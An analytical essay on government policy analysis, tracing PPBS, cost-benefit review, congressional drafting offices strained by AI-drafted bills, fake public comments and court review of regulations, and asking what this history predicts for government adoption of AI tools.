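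These gaps also affect the national totals. In its 2005 report, OMB estimated the annual cost of federal regulation at $34 billion to $39 billion. *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006) called this an underestimate because so much was missing, and compared it with a study sponsored by the Small Business Administration that used a different method and estimated about $1 trillion.

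AI could fill most of these blanks quickly. A model asked for net benefits and three alternatives will supply both, and the analysis would score well on Hahn's checklist. Until now, a complete analysis has been weak evidence that somebody did the work. Once an agency can produce one in twenty minutes, readers will be able to infer almost nothing about an analysis's accuracy from its completeness.

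### The lawyers who draft for the House

A bill needs checking long before anyone can observe its effects. In the US House of Representatives, most of that checking falls to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, a nonpartisan group of lawyers who turn members' ideas into legal text. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025), by the office's head, reports that the office prepared 30,494 bills in the two years of the 118th Congress, which ended in January 2025. Members introduced only 10,564 bills in that time, so at least 65% of the bills the office prepared were never introduced. The office also prepared 21,484 amendments, so each of its 68 attorneys averaged roughly three bills or amendments every two working days.

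In the first 60 days of the next Congress, requests rose by 72%, from 3,271 to 5,623. Burke did not attribute the increase to AI, and the number of bills introduced had been growing since 2015, well before chatbots could draft them.

The office grew from 47 attorneys in 2018 to 78 by March 2026, according to Burke's testimony that month, cited by Stan (2026) in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*. The share with less than ten years' service rose from 40% to 58%. Average experience fell from 15.5 years in 2018 to 12.1 in April 2025, mostly because of the new recruits, while the attorneys' combined experience rose from about 730 years to 880. But Burke described a "training bottleneck", because the specialists who handle the hardest drafting in a field also have to train its newcomers. The Budget Bureau had a similar problem in the 1960s.

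Burke also described a new "formatting only" track, which lets a congressional office that already has a text ask the lawyers to format it without legal review. This makes sense for a bill that a member introduces to make a point and doesn't expect to pass. It also means that a staffer can take a model's draft to introduction without one of these lawyers assessing what it does.

Congressional staff already use AI for such work. One Republican aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he writes amendments to spending bills with Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. Many staffers said they knew about its weaknesses, including that it sometimes invents bills. In August 2026, Politico reported that AI drafts were overwhelming the House lawyers. The drafts' errors included wrong terms and citations, according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*.

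Wade Ballou, who headed the office until 2024, gave Politico the example of a model that picks the wrong form of support. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) quotes his list of "tax credit, tax deduction, tax exclusion or a grant". The form determines who gets the money. A $1,000 deduction saves $370 for someone whose top tax rate is 37%, $120 for someone whose top rate is 12%, and nothing for someone who owes no income tax. A $1,000 grant gives each of them $1,000. A staffer who types "give families $1,000 towards childcare" has not said which form the member wants, and people reading a fluent draft may not notice that nobody decided.

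Politico reported that the lawyers now spend more time fixing AI drafts than they would need to write the bills themselves. It interviewed eight current and former officials, and the direct quotation supporting the claim comes from one anonymous person who had advised the office on the technology. The claim is plausible, since a lawyer who rewrites a bad draft must work out what the member wanted and also find what the model got wrong. But nobody has published timings, or even the share of requests that arrive with an AI draft.

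### Cheaper drafts and busier checkers

Even good AI drafts can overload the people who check them. Suppose a bill takes 10 hours to draft and 5 to check, and AI cuts drafting to 1 hour but doesn't shorten checking. If legislators then ask for three times as many bills because they are easier to write, the checkers' workload triples.

| | Before AI | With AI, same volume | With AI, triple volume |
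|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Drafting hours | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Checking hours | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Total hours | 15 | 6 | 18 |
| Hours per bill | 15 | 6 | 6 |

The work per bill falls from 15 hours to 6, so a minister could truthfully say that each bill takes 60% less work. But the checkers' total work rises from 5 hours to 15, because they now have three bills to check instead of one. If the legislature hires nobody, they can spend only 1 hour and 40 minutes on each bill, or check one bill fully and leave the other two unchecked. Moving drafters to checking would help only if they are qualified to do it.

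The House lawyers are in a slightly different position because they used to do both jobs. If staffers sent them AI drafts that needed only the usual 5 hours of checking, three bills would take 15 hours, as long as one bill took before. If each draft also needed 12 hours of repair before checking, the three would take 51 hours. The interview evidence therefore matters a great deal, but the office would learn much more by timing a few hundred requests with and without AI drafts.

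Other parts of Congress had been losing staff who could do such checks long before this. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that the chamber's committee staffs are about 40% smaller than in 1980, and that expert staff at the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Budget Office have fallen by 45% since the mid-1970s. Other countries face the problem too. Michelle Daley, head of the Commonwealth's association of legislative drafters, said in the Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026) that AI output needs very careful checking, particularly in the Caribbean. Many laws there are not online, so a model may have to reconstruct them from news stories, and the countries with the fewest drafters may therefore need to do the most checking.

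### Comments that nobody wrote

Members of the public who comment on proposed rules also check regulators' work. An agency must answer the significant points they raise, or a court may strike down the rule. Automated comments were a problem before language models. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules were fake. One college student had submitted more than 7 million of them under invented names.

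Those comments were fairly easy to spot in bulk because so many shared the same wording. In 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, showed that a language model could avoid this repetition. Weiss used GPT-2, a very weak model by present standards, to write 1,001 different comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program and submitted them to the federal website. They made up more than half of all comments received. People Weiss asked to distinguish them from human comments did no better than guessing. Weiss then told the agency, which removed them.

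An agency can answer a million copies of one letter together, but a thousand comments that each raise a slightly different technical point might take its staff months. The agency would naturally have another model sort the comments, and the time people spend checking the results would then depend on how much officials trust the sorting. British officials spent 22 hours checking the 50,000 water reform responses that the AI tool Consult had sorted, or less than two seconds per response.

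AI also helps people who have something real to report but don't know how to write to a regulator. A nurse can dictate an account of a dangerous device and submit a better comment by letting a model tidy it up. Banning AI-written comments would therefore be a mistake, even if an agency could enforce the ban. The agency needs to know whether a real person stands behind the comment and whether its facts are right, and it can't tell either from the prose.

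### The world without the law

Nobody can check the simulated effects of a law as directly as a forecast of rain, because even after the law takes effect, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Suppose a simulation predicts that a new child benefit will lead 5,000 parents to leave work, and 8,000 leave after Parliament enacts it. The prediction was too low if the benefit caused all 8,000 departures, but too high if a recession would have pushed 4,000 of those parents out anyway. Deciding which is true requires an estimate of how many would have left without the benefit, and that estimate can also be wrong.

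Nobody can observe the effects of a draft that parliament rejects. If a ministry simulates 100 versions of a bill and parliament enacts one, the ministry can never test its forecasts for the other 99, including any that led it to drop a better version.

Researchers can measure a law's effects more accurately when it covers only some people, because they can use the rest as a comparison. They can't do this with a national law that applies to everybody on the same day. EPA's rules for pulp and paper mills applied only to certain mills, so Wayne Gray and Ronald Shadbegian compared those mills with the others. Morgenstern reports that chloroform releases fell almost exactly as EPA had predicted, some other pollutants fell by about half as much as predicted, and fine dust showed no significant fall. One rule produced both a very good forecast and a very bad one, and no single test of the agency's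 model would have revealed both.

People also change their behaviour in response to a law, sometimes in ways that earlier data doesn't suggest. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may fail under another for this reason. In the 1970s, US officials expected a strict limit on a chemical in beef to force the destruction of at least 17,000 cattle. Farmers acted to avoid the losses, and only three cows had to be destroyed. Language-model agents are supposed to capture such reactions, and they may well do better than a fixed formula. But they learn from accounts of how people behaved under old laws, and no record of the farmers' response existed before they made it.

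Testing on old laws, the obvious remedy, is less reliable for simulations that use language models than for older methods, because the model's training data probably includes what happened. The best bill forecasts in Le and colleagues' tests had this weakness. A clean test needs laws passed after the model's training ended and several years for their effects to appear, by which time the ministry will have replaced the model.

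Luo, Arora and Guirado argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) that the usual measures of predictive accuracy fail here because the comparison is missing. They compare an unvalidated simulation to a "Magic 8 Ball", a toy that answers questions at random. They also worry that once an unchecked figure from a simulation is in the official record, analysts may use it as the baseline for the next model and then judge better estimates against an early error.

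### Can stronger models do the checking?

The three-bill example assumed that checking still takes 5 hours. If AI cut that to 1 hour and 40 minutes without missing more errors, the checkers could handle triple the volume in the same time. This seems quite achievable for part of the work. Ordinary software can confirm that a cited section of the US Code exists, and a model can then judge whether the section relates to the clause that cites it.

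A long bill might have 300 cross-references, 3 of them wrong. A checking model that catches 90% of wrong references and wrongly flags 2% of correct ones would flag about 9 in total. A lawyer could examine those 9 carefully instead of skimming all 300, and on average 0.3 errors would remain instead of 3. The checker would catch fewer errors if it tended to make the same mistakes as the drafter, as two copies of the same model probably would. An office that drafts with one company's model should therefore check with another company's.

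The evidence on legal accuracy is mixed and goes out of date quickly. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested AI research tools from two leading legal publishers and found that they gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI gave about 200 research questions to four AI tools and a group of lawyers. The tools scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. Current models are better than the tools in either test, so a legislature that refuses to let AI check its bills because lawyers are more reliable may be wrong about which is more reliable. But an examiner can look up the answers to research questions. The mistake Ballou described is different, because a deduction can be legally correct and still be the wrong choice for the member who wanted a grant.

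Better forecasting would help too, though less than it might seem. A model can build a record on questions such as whether a bill will pass by June, because everyone learns the answer in June. A good record on those questions is some reason to trust the model's other judgments. But a minister can't learn from it how accurately the model predicts the number of parents who will leave work because of a benefit, since nobody ever gives the model a definite score on such questions.

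Some of the most useful checking may come before the model drafts anything. TaxProf Blog describes how Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, questioned committee staff about their choices, the consequences and the alternatives, and wrote the text only after they had answered. In the mid-1990s the House's tax committee began to require legislative text before its meetings, so this practice was weakening long before chatbots. The blog suggests that staff could recover some of it by using AI to work through questions instead of requesting a finished bill. A model set up this way would respond to the childcare request with a question about whether families who owe no tax should get the $1,000, and would not draft the text until the staffer had found out.

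## Why PPBS was abandoned and cost-benefit review lasted

Ward Hussey could insist on answers because a committee that wanted a tax bill needed his office to write it. The civilian planning staffs of the 1960s had no similar leverage, because an agency's budget went to the president every winter even if the Program Memoranda behind it were poor or unfinished.

### Sixteen agencies after four years

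In 1969 Keith Marvin, of the General Accounting Office, and Andrew Rouse, of the Budget Bureau, published a survey of PPBS in 16 agencies, based on more than 400 interviews. They sorted the agencies into five groups, since the same instructions had produced very different results. PPBS had taken hold where the agency head wanted analysis and used it, and where there were enough capable analysts to supply it. These conditions probably went together, because good analysts had little reason to join an agency whose head would not read their work. In an article the same year, Rouse, Edwin Harper and Fred Kramer concluded that agencies generally still planned and budgeted much as they had before.

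PPBS never had enough analysts. In an oral history held by the LBJ Library (1986), William Gorham, who ran analysis at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, remembered the Budget Bureau trying to get each department to hire a "PPBS person". Some two dozen departments and agencies were looking for such people at once, so many filled the posts from the staff they already had. People with no training in the work became "policy analysts" because the instructions called for some. The Bureau received a great many five-year tables, which these staff could fill in without training.

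### Why the civilian system ended

In June 1971 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies that they no longer had to send multi-year plans, Program Memoranda or special studies with their budgets. The next budget went to Congress on schedule without these documents.

Wildavsky had by then argued, in "Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS" (1969), that nobody knew how to list all of a government's objectives, attach every activity to one of them and measure the results. Agencies therefore produced huge quantities of data, he wrote, that affected very few decisions. He considered Defense a misleading model because it had started with a small group of talented people who had studied military problems for years at RAND, and with a Secretary who understood what they wrote. He wanted to free analysis from the budget calendar so that a few good people could work on a few important questions.

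White (1971), in *The Impact of Management Science on Political Decision Making*, called Wildavsky's claim that nobody could do PPBS inaccurate and trivial. The Defense Department and several large companies had done it before 1965, and some civilian agencies had run early versions. White added that Wildavsky never said what would count as doing it properly. This is a fair answer to the general claim, but the organisations on White's list had mostly chosen the method and had time to learn it. Johnson's order gave 22 departments and agencies a few months, and Wildavsky was roughly right that they could not do it.

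White also thought some complaints, especially about paperwork, would fade as the novelty wore off. The paper is dated March 1971, three months before the requirement ended.

Allen Schick, a political scientist who studied budgeting, gave a different explanation in "A Death in the Bureaucracy" (1973). He listed several causes, including hasty introduction, a shortage of analysts and data, and weak leadership. The most important, in his view, was that PPBS never became part of how officials routinely prepared and defended budgets. Analysts wrote memoranda in one office while budget officers in another negotiated the figures that Congress voted on.

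Havens, who was in the Budget Bureau at the time, described the same gap. The people running the old budget process felt threatened by the new one, and the analysts often left them out, hinting that they "should stick to counting beans". The analysts therefore lost the help of colleagues who knew which programs had support in Congress and which figures were unreliable. But budget officers had found it useful to ask for costs, benefits and later-year effects, and they kept asking as part of their ordinary work after the instructions lapsed in 1971. Havens thought analysis became effective partly because people stopped treating it as something special.

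Schick and Wildavsky disagree about the remedy more than about the facts. Schick thought analysis needed a closer tie to the budget, while Wildavsky thought that tie had stifled it. Havens's account of the 1970s favours Schick. Harlow (1973), in *On the Decline and Possible Fall of PPBS*, leans towards Wildavsky, arguing that the system failed for exactly the reasons its early critics had given and that its productive parts never needed the overall framework.

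Defense is the best test of these explanations because it used the same system and kept it. The system's survival there counts against the view that the method was impossible. It fits Schick's explanation well, because Charles Hitch was both the comptroller and the head of the early program analysts. A military force left out of the approved program had little chance of being funded, so staff could not ignore the paperwork.

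The Defense Department's planning system was hard to ignore and had lasted some sixty years by 2024, but few of its users would have designed it that way. Congress set up a commission to review it, and the commission's final report of March 2024 made 28 recommendations in five areas, according to Decision Lens (2024), a company that sells planning software and so has an interest in reform. The commission wanted to replace the system, largely because a process that fixes spending years ahead is slow to adopt new technology.

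### Two studies that changed policy

Some PPBS analysis mattered. In 1966 Gorham's staff studied health programs for mothers and children. They compared what the same amount of money would achieve in poor areas if spent on comprehensive care or on examining children early and treating what doctors found. Early examination and treatment looked like a good way to prevent lasting disabilities. Johnson asked Congress for a program along these lines in early 1967, and amendments to the Social Security Act that year required state Medicaid programs to screen and treat poor children, which they must still do.

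The analysts had less influence over how the screening requirement was carried out. It was due to take effect in July 1969, but the department did not issue full regulations until late 1971, and many states were slow to comply even then. Showing that early treatment was worth the money did not give the analysts power to make states pay for it.

This success also bears on the argument between Schick and Wildavsky. It came from a special study of one question, which is what Wildavsky recommended, and owed little to the program structure or the five-year tables. But the study could also inform a pending decision, because the administration was preparing a legislative program and wanted proposals on children. A tie to a pending decision apparently mattered more than a tie to the budget.

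Cost-benefit review has a better-known success in EPA's 1985 study *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, by Joel Schwartz and colleagues. The table gives the study's estimates, rounded and in 1983 dollars, for 1986, the first full year of the new limit.

| Effect in 1986 | Value |
|---|---|
| Fewer heart attacks, strokes and deaths from high blood pressure in adults | +$5,900 million |
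| Lower maintenance costs for vehicles | +$910 million |
| Less medical care and special schooling for children | +$600 million |
| Less of other pollutants | +$220 million |
| Better fuel economy | +$190 million |
| Higher refining costs | −$610 million |
| Net benefit | +$7,210 million |

Three-quarters of the benefits come from the first row. EPA left that row out when it justified the rule, because the research linking lead to blood pressure was very new. The remaining benefits came to about $1,920 million, more than three times the cost. Leaded fuel corroded spark plugs and exhausts, so savings on vehicle maintenance alone would have covered the cost. The figure for children was low because it counted only the cost of treating and teaching children with high blood lead, not the harm itself.

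The final rule cut the lead limit from 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline to 0.5 in July 1985 and 0.1 in January 1986, a reduction of about 91%. OIRA had instructions to stop rules whose costs exceeded their benefits, and it had little ground to object to this one.

Neither study is typical. People remember the lead analysis because the benefits exceeded the costs by so much and the policy worked, and few rules both save motorists money and protect their children. But the case showed environmental officials that the cost-benefit requirement, which they had seen as Reagan's weapon against them, could help them win.

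### What kept cost-benefit review alive

Under PPBS, the budget had a fixed deadline and went ahead without late memoranda, so a missing study hurt the analysts. Most regulations have no fixed deadline, so a rule waits if its analysis is late or OIRA dislikes it. That delay hurts the agency, and the officials who want the rule have to finish or revise the analysis.

OIRA could not have kept its power to hold a rule without presidents' support. Stuart Shapiro, who worked at OIRA from 1998 to 2003 and is now a dean at Rutgers University, explains in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* that analysis made the effects of a rule easier to see, which helped the White House supervise agencies that Congress had created. When the analysis contradicted what the president wanted, the president's preference almost always won. Presidents could therefore use the analysis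 to control agencies without having to follow its results, which was as useful to Clinton as to Reagan.

Early opponents of cost-benefit analysis thought it was bound to be biased against regulation, because costs are easier to count than benefits. As economists got better at measuring the benefits of clean air and longer lives, the analyses increasingly supported strict rules. This gave supporters of regulation a reason to defend a requirement they had once attacked.

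Courts gave agencies another reason to keep economists. Judges could strike down a rule if the agency had justified it poorly, and a new president could not remove that risk with a memorandum.

Cost-benefit review did not need good analysis to survive. Most of the analyses from the late 1990s that Hahn and colleagues examined had no figure for net benefits, yet by then the review had been running for more than fifteen years and was in no danger of being abandoned. People demanded it because they wanted to control rules or defend them, and a rather thin analysis was often enough for both purposes.

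### The October 2025 memo

On 21 October 2025 Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of OIRA, signed a memorandum on how his office would handle the repeal of regulations. The National Law Review noted that the guidance lacks the force of law but expected it to influence agencies considerably. The memorandum followed at least two executive orders, a presidential memorandum and two other memos on the same subject, according to Lewis's *The Trump Administration's Latest Strategy to Rush Deregulation*. E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda* reported that agencies were missing the deadlines in Trump's first regulatory agenda and that courts were repeatedly blocking the administration's proposals. Johnson had a similar problem in the 1960s, when he complained that agencies were slow to take up PPBS.

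OIRA's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* attributes the slow pace of issuing and removing rules to "ossification", the accumulation of procedures. To speed up repeals, it limits OIRA's reviews to 28 days instead of the usual 90, or to 14 days when an agency considers the rule being repealed unlawful on its face. Reviews of very complex repeals may take longer. Agencies may also presume that a repeal does not require the separate consultations with states and tribes that a new rule might.

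Clark also urged agencies to skip public comment for facially unlawful rules. The legal argument is that an agency has no power to keep an unlawful rule, so comments could not change the outcome. This makes sense for a rule that a court has already rejected, but the memo applies it to rules that no court has considered, provided the agency is convinced they are unlawful and has "a reasonably good chance of success" in litigation. *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started* (2025), an essay on the memo in The Regulatory Review, points out that deciding what is lawful is ultimately the courts' job.

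If the Transportation Department met its 30-day target for drafting a repeal and OIRA took its 14 days to review the draft, the repeal could be ready in about six weeks, without comment from anyone who relied on the rule.

The memo's approach to analysis is less sweeping than its critics sometimes suggest. It allows agencies to describe some benefits of deregulation without quantifying them, chiefly the value of leaving people and firms free to act as they choose. Clark's example of a rule that needs no figures is one on the use of the American flag on wine and spirits labels, whereas a rule on pesticide disposal would need them. Elsewhere Clark warned agencies not to "eschew quantification when quantification is possible", citing statutes and a Supreme Court ruling that required EPA to consider cost. He also made a good argument for repeals based on experience. Officials wrote the original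 rules from forecasts, and if the results show that those forecasts were wrong, agencies have a reason to reconsider the rules. To use that argument, an agency would need the kind of follow-up study that almost no agency carries out.

The deadlines may therefore matter more than the exemptions. If an agency describes "private freedom" in words when it could have estimated what the public loses, a reviewer with two weeks is unlikely to send the analysis back.

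### Has the shared norm ended?

Shapiro argues that the memo may end an era in which presidents of both parties acted as if they accepted that analysis led to better rules, even though they sometimes ignored inconvenient analyses. The memo formally permits ignoring the analysis when repeal would be costly. A future president who favours regulation now has little reason to demand detailed analysis of strict rules on pollution or worker safety. Shapiro concludes that cost-benefit analysis can survive only outside the executive branch.

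As an invented example, suppose two parties take turns in the White House. A party loses 2 points when required analysis delays its own administration's rules, and gains 3 points when the requirement restrains the other party. If both keep the requirement, each gains a net 1 point over two terms. If one party exempts its own actions while the other keeps the requirement, the first gains 3 points and the second loses 2. The second party will then want an exemption too, and both will end up with nothing, even if no president dislikes analysis.

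The argument has two problems. The first Trump administration had already capped costs without counting benefits in 2017, which by Shapiro's own account essentially discarded the old framework. Biden nevertheless went back to analysis and expanded it, so the norm has survived one serious breach, although Shapiro could reply that Biden's revisions mostly made the analysis more favourable to the rules he wanted. The example also leaves out the main reason presidents have kept OIRA, which is that it gives them control over their own agencies regardless of what the other party does.

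White House review, then, seems more likely to last than the analysis that used to go with it. Clinton's order still requires both. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *An executive order to make freedom mandatory* proposes a new order, and eventually a law, to make the memo's approach permanent. Until then, another president could quickly withdraw the memo, much as the budget office withdrew PPBS.

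### Mandates and gates for AI

The two histories suggest what will happen when governments officially adopt AI systems. If a government orders every agency to use a drafting or simulation tool but does not supply people who understand it, most agencies will produce the required output, attach it to whatever they already planned to do, and stop when the order lapses. If decisions cannot proceed without the tool's output, the tool will last even if its analysis is poor.

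Suppose a parliament wants a simulation of every bill. It could require ministries to attach the results to the explanatory memorandum. Within a year or two, most of these attachments would probably look alike, and few members would open them. Alternatively, it could bar committees from voting on a bill until the results are in. Ministries would then hire people who understand the simulation and learn which assumptions produce favorable results. Requiring results before a vote is much more likely to last, but it also gives ministries much more reason to game the simulation.

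Some current systems already fit one description or the other. Virginia ordered all state agencies to use Vulcan's software to look for cuts, a government-wide mandate like Johnson's. Glenn Youngkin, the governor who issued the order, left office in January 2026, so the state is a good place to test the prediction. If agencies keep using the software under governors who didn't choose it, they probably find it useful, and if they drop it, they were using it because of the reduction target. The tool at the Department of Housing and Urban Development was more likely to last, because staff had to justify rejecting its recommendations. Software that sorts public comments is even more likely to last, because an agency has to deal with the comments before it can finish a rule, and it can hardly switch the software off once it has lost the staff who used to read them.

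The evidence for this prediction is limited. PPBS and cost-benefit review differed in many ways besides the gate, and two systems in one country are a small sample. The comparison within PPBS is more persuasive, because Defense and the civilian agencies had the same procedures and different results. But Defense also had better analysts and a more determined Secretary, so even there we can't attribute the whole difference to the gate.

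AI also differs from both systems in how people come to use it, which could make part of the prediction wrong. Budget officers filled in the PPBS tables because the Budget Bureau told them to, and they stopped when it no longer did. Language models have spread largely without such orders. No one had to tell the councillor in Porto Alegre to use ChatGPT, or Monique Priestley in Vermont to research data protection with a language model. Withdrawing a mandate does not stop people from using tools they took up without one. A government can block the tools on office computers, but staff can still use them on their phones.

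White argued in 1971 that whether analysis was an unbearable burden depended on whether it replaced other work or added to it, which helps explain the difference. PPBS added work because officials had to produce the new program budget and then convert it back into the old accounts for Congress. A model that drafts an amendment replaces an evening of its user's work. Any extra work falls on other people, such as the House lawyers who have to repair the draft.

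When using AI is voluntary, officials mostly use it where it saves them time, so its use for writing and summarising should keep spreading with or without official encouragement. Using simulation to compare a bill with three serious alternatives usually makes more work for the person who asks for it, and may produce an answer that the minister doesn't want. A few officials will make the comparison anyway out of curiosity or conscience, as some did in 1966. The rest will probably do it only if somebody has the authority to hold up the bill until they have. PPBS had nobody with that kind of authority in the civilian agencies.

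## Which controls on analysis worked

Congress gained something closer to that authority in 1974, when it created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Before then, the president's budget office produced most of the figures in budget debates, and members who doubted them had few analysts of their own. Alice Rivlin, the CBO's first director, had earlier run the analysis office that William Gorham had led at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, so she brought some experience of PPBS to Congress.

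### A second set of estimates

The CBO must estimate the cost of almost every bill that a full committee approves. It doesn't recommend policies, and its analysts gain nothing if a bill passes. It has often disappointed the party in power. In 1977 it reported that President Carter's energy plan would save less oil than Carter claimed, which annoyed the Democrats who ran both houses. In 1994 it estimated that President Clinton's health plan would add $74 billion to deficits over six years, although the administration had promised savings. Neither house voted on the plan, but much else went wrong for Clinton that year, so it's unclear how much the estimate contributed. The 2010 health law shows the CBO's influence more clearly, because the sponsors cut and rearranged the bill until its estimated ten-year cost came close to President Obama's target of $900 billion.

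The CBO's forecasts are decent but not remarkable. In a 2015 review of its own record, it found that its two-year revenue forecasts had been about 1% too high on average and its six-year forecasts about 5% too high, largely because recessions are hard to foresee. The effects of a single law are even harder to forecast. In 2010 the CBO expected 21 million people to get insurance through the health law's new marketplaces in 2016, and roughly half that many did. This error made the subsidies look more expensive than they turned out to be, the opposite of what the law's sponsors wanted. Even a fairly inaccurate outside estimate can be a useful check on a bill's supporters, as long as its errors don't tend to favor the bill.

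The CBO could score an AI-drafted bill like any other, since it needs only the text. An increase in bills would not immediately overwhelm the office, because it owes a formal estimate only for the several hundred that committees approve, out of the thousands introduced each year. The pressure would come from staff who want informal estimates while they are still drafting. A staffer who can produce fifty versions of a tax credit in an afternoon will want fifty scores, and the CBO will have to choose whose requests to answer.

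The CBO also estimates only some of a law's effects. If a bill required the factory equipment in the hypothetical example, the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 would require the CBO to report the $1,000 million cost to private firms, but no law requires it to estimate the 8 deaths a year that the equipment would prevent. Congress would get an independent estimate of the cost but would have to rely on the bill's supporters for an estimate of the benefit.

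### Boards that review the analysis

The European Commission proposes nearly all of the European Union's laws, and its departments write an impact assessment for most major proposals. Since 2015, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a small group of Commission officials and outside experts, has reviewed the departments' draft assessments, including the estimates in them. A department that gets a negative opinion must revise and resubmit its draft. After two negative opinions, the proposal can go ahead only if a Commission vice-president puts it to the commissioners for a political decision.

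The Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a little over 40% of first drafts in 2016 and 2017, and 28% in 2018. It is hard to tell whether these rejections led to better laws. Most rejected drafts pass on the second attempt. The second opinion in the Board's *Impact assessment / Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation*, on disclosure rules for investment funds, was "positive with reservations", which let the proposal proceed with the remaining objections on record. The Board's 2025 annual report tracks average quality from the first submission to the second and beyond. But the Board awards the quality marks itself, so a department could raise its marks by learning what the Board likes, without learning much about the policy.

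The easiest way to avoid a negative opinion on an impact assessment is not to write one. In 2025 the Commission presented ten "omnibus" packages, which amend many laws at once in the name of simplification. The first six covered more than 50 existing laws, according to *The omnibus for simplification process*, a study by RegWatchEurope, a network of national review bodies. The Swedish Better Regulation Council (2026) noted that the Commission's impact assessments were missing.

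The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) concerns three sets of proposals that the Commission had exempted as urgent. The Commission cited its leadership's political priorities for an omnibus on corporate sustainability, geopolitical shifts for proposals on migrant smuggling, and farmers' protests for proposals on agricultural policy. Other Commission departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the omnibus. The Ombudsman found maladministration, partly because the Commission interpreted "urgent" so broadly that its leaders could declare anything urgent.

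The Commission then promised to record and explain its exemptions and to publish a shorter analytical document within three months of each urgent proposal. The farm law passed in under two months, and its analytical document appeared seven months later, according to GRC Report's *EU Watchdog Warns Commission on Rushed Omnibus Process*. Under the new deadline, the document could still have come after the vote. In April 2026 the Commission also listed "political context creating a need for urgent action" among its criteria for urgency, a criterion that excludes very little. The Ombudsman, who can't block a proposal, closed the cases in June.

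National boards can be just as easy to ignore. In Sweden, the share of acceptable impact assessments fell to 41% in 2025 from around 60% in earlier years, according to the Swedish Better Regulation Council's *Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise* (2026). The council issued a record 252 opinions that year, but it only advises and could not stop the bad assessments.

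If a model can draft an assessment over a weekend, a department can hardly plead lack of time, its best excuse for skipping one. But a board that judges documents is easily impressed by fluent ones. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, warns that if agencies' incentives stay the same, AI may improve the look of their justifications without improving their decisions. To tell whether AI had improved more than the look, the Board would have to test the simulation behind the document, which would require the code and people who can run it.

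### What judges did to regulations

Unlike the Ombudsman, American judges can strike down a regulation. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets them do so if the regulation is arbitrary or capricious, for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its own evidence.

In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA banned nearly all products containing asbestos. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), an appeals court threw out most of the ban. The statute required the least burdensome rule that gave adequate protection, but EPA had compared a total ban with doing nothing and had not worked out the costs and benefits of the options in between. EPA estimated that banning asbestos pipe would save three lives over 13 years at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million per life.

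The criticism of the analysis was largely fair, but it had much wider effects. EPA banned no other existing chemical under that provision for more than twenty-five years. Congress rewrote the statute in 2016, and in 2024 the agency banned the last type of asbestos still in use.

*Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011) had a more constructive result. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had issued a rule that let large, long-term shareholders put their own board candidates on a company's ballot. The court found that the SEC had framed the costs and benefits "inconsistently and opportunistically". The SEC gave up the rule and in 2012 issued guidance to involve its economists from the start of rulemaking. The economist Jerry Ellig later scored the SEC's analyses from before and after the case and found that the later ones were better.

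In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate mercury from power plants. The rule would cost about $9.6 billion a year. EPA could put a dollar value on only $4 million to $6 million a year of benefits from reducing mercury, but it estimated total benefits at $37 billion to $90 billion a year, nearly all from the fine particles that the same equipment would remove. The Court did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis or decide whether EPA could count the benefits of removing those particles. By then most plants had complied, and the rule stayed in force while EPA wrote a new justification. In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles.

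Court review therefore changes what agencies write and sometimes whom they hire, but its effect on which rules survive is less consistent. Phillips and Moffa (2026) observe that agencies across the government frequently lose such cases. Their example is an SEC rule on share buybacks. In 2023 an appeals court gave the SEC 30 days to fix its analysis, then struck the rule down when the SEC could not. They also cite a study by Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein of appeals court decisions on the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board from 1996 to 2006, which found that judges were more likely to uphold an agency when its decision matched the politics of the party that had appointed them.

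Many lawyers complain that fear of these cases slows rulemaking. *Good Cause for Goodness’ Sake*, an article on public comments, argues that appeals courts have crippled the comment process by adding procedures that the 1946 act does not contain. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst described how the traffic safety agency, after losing in court, turned from writing safety standards to recalling defective cars. But Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found little sign of a general slowdown in several decades of federal rules. The harm probably falls on a few ambitious rules, such as the asbestos ban, and would hardly change an average.

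AI could lighten this burden. An agency that can draft a careful answer to every serious comment in a week has less to fear from a judge who expects one. But it could also use AI to hide a weak decision in a thousand pages of reasons.

### An AI-drafted rule in court

Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, start from how courts treat older computer models. An agency that relies on a model must explain its assumptions and defend them if challenged. By the same reasoning, an agency that relies on a language model would have to explain why it chose that model, how it prompted it and how it checked the results. DOGE's plan for cutting regulations allowed a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal. It also allowed a hundredth of a second per public comment, or under three hours of one employee's time for a million comments.

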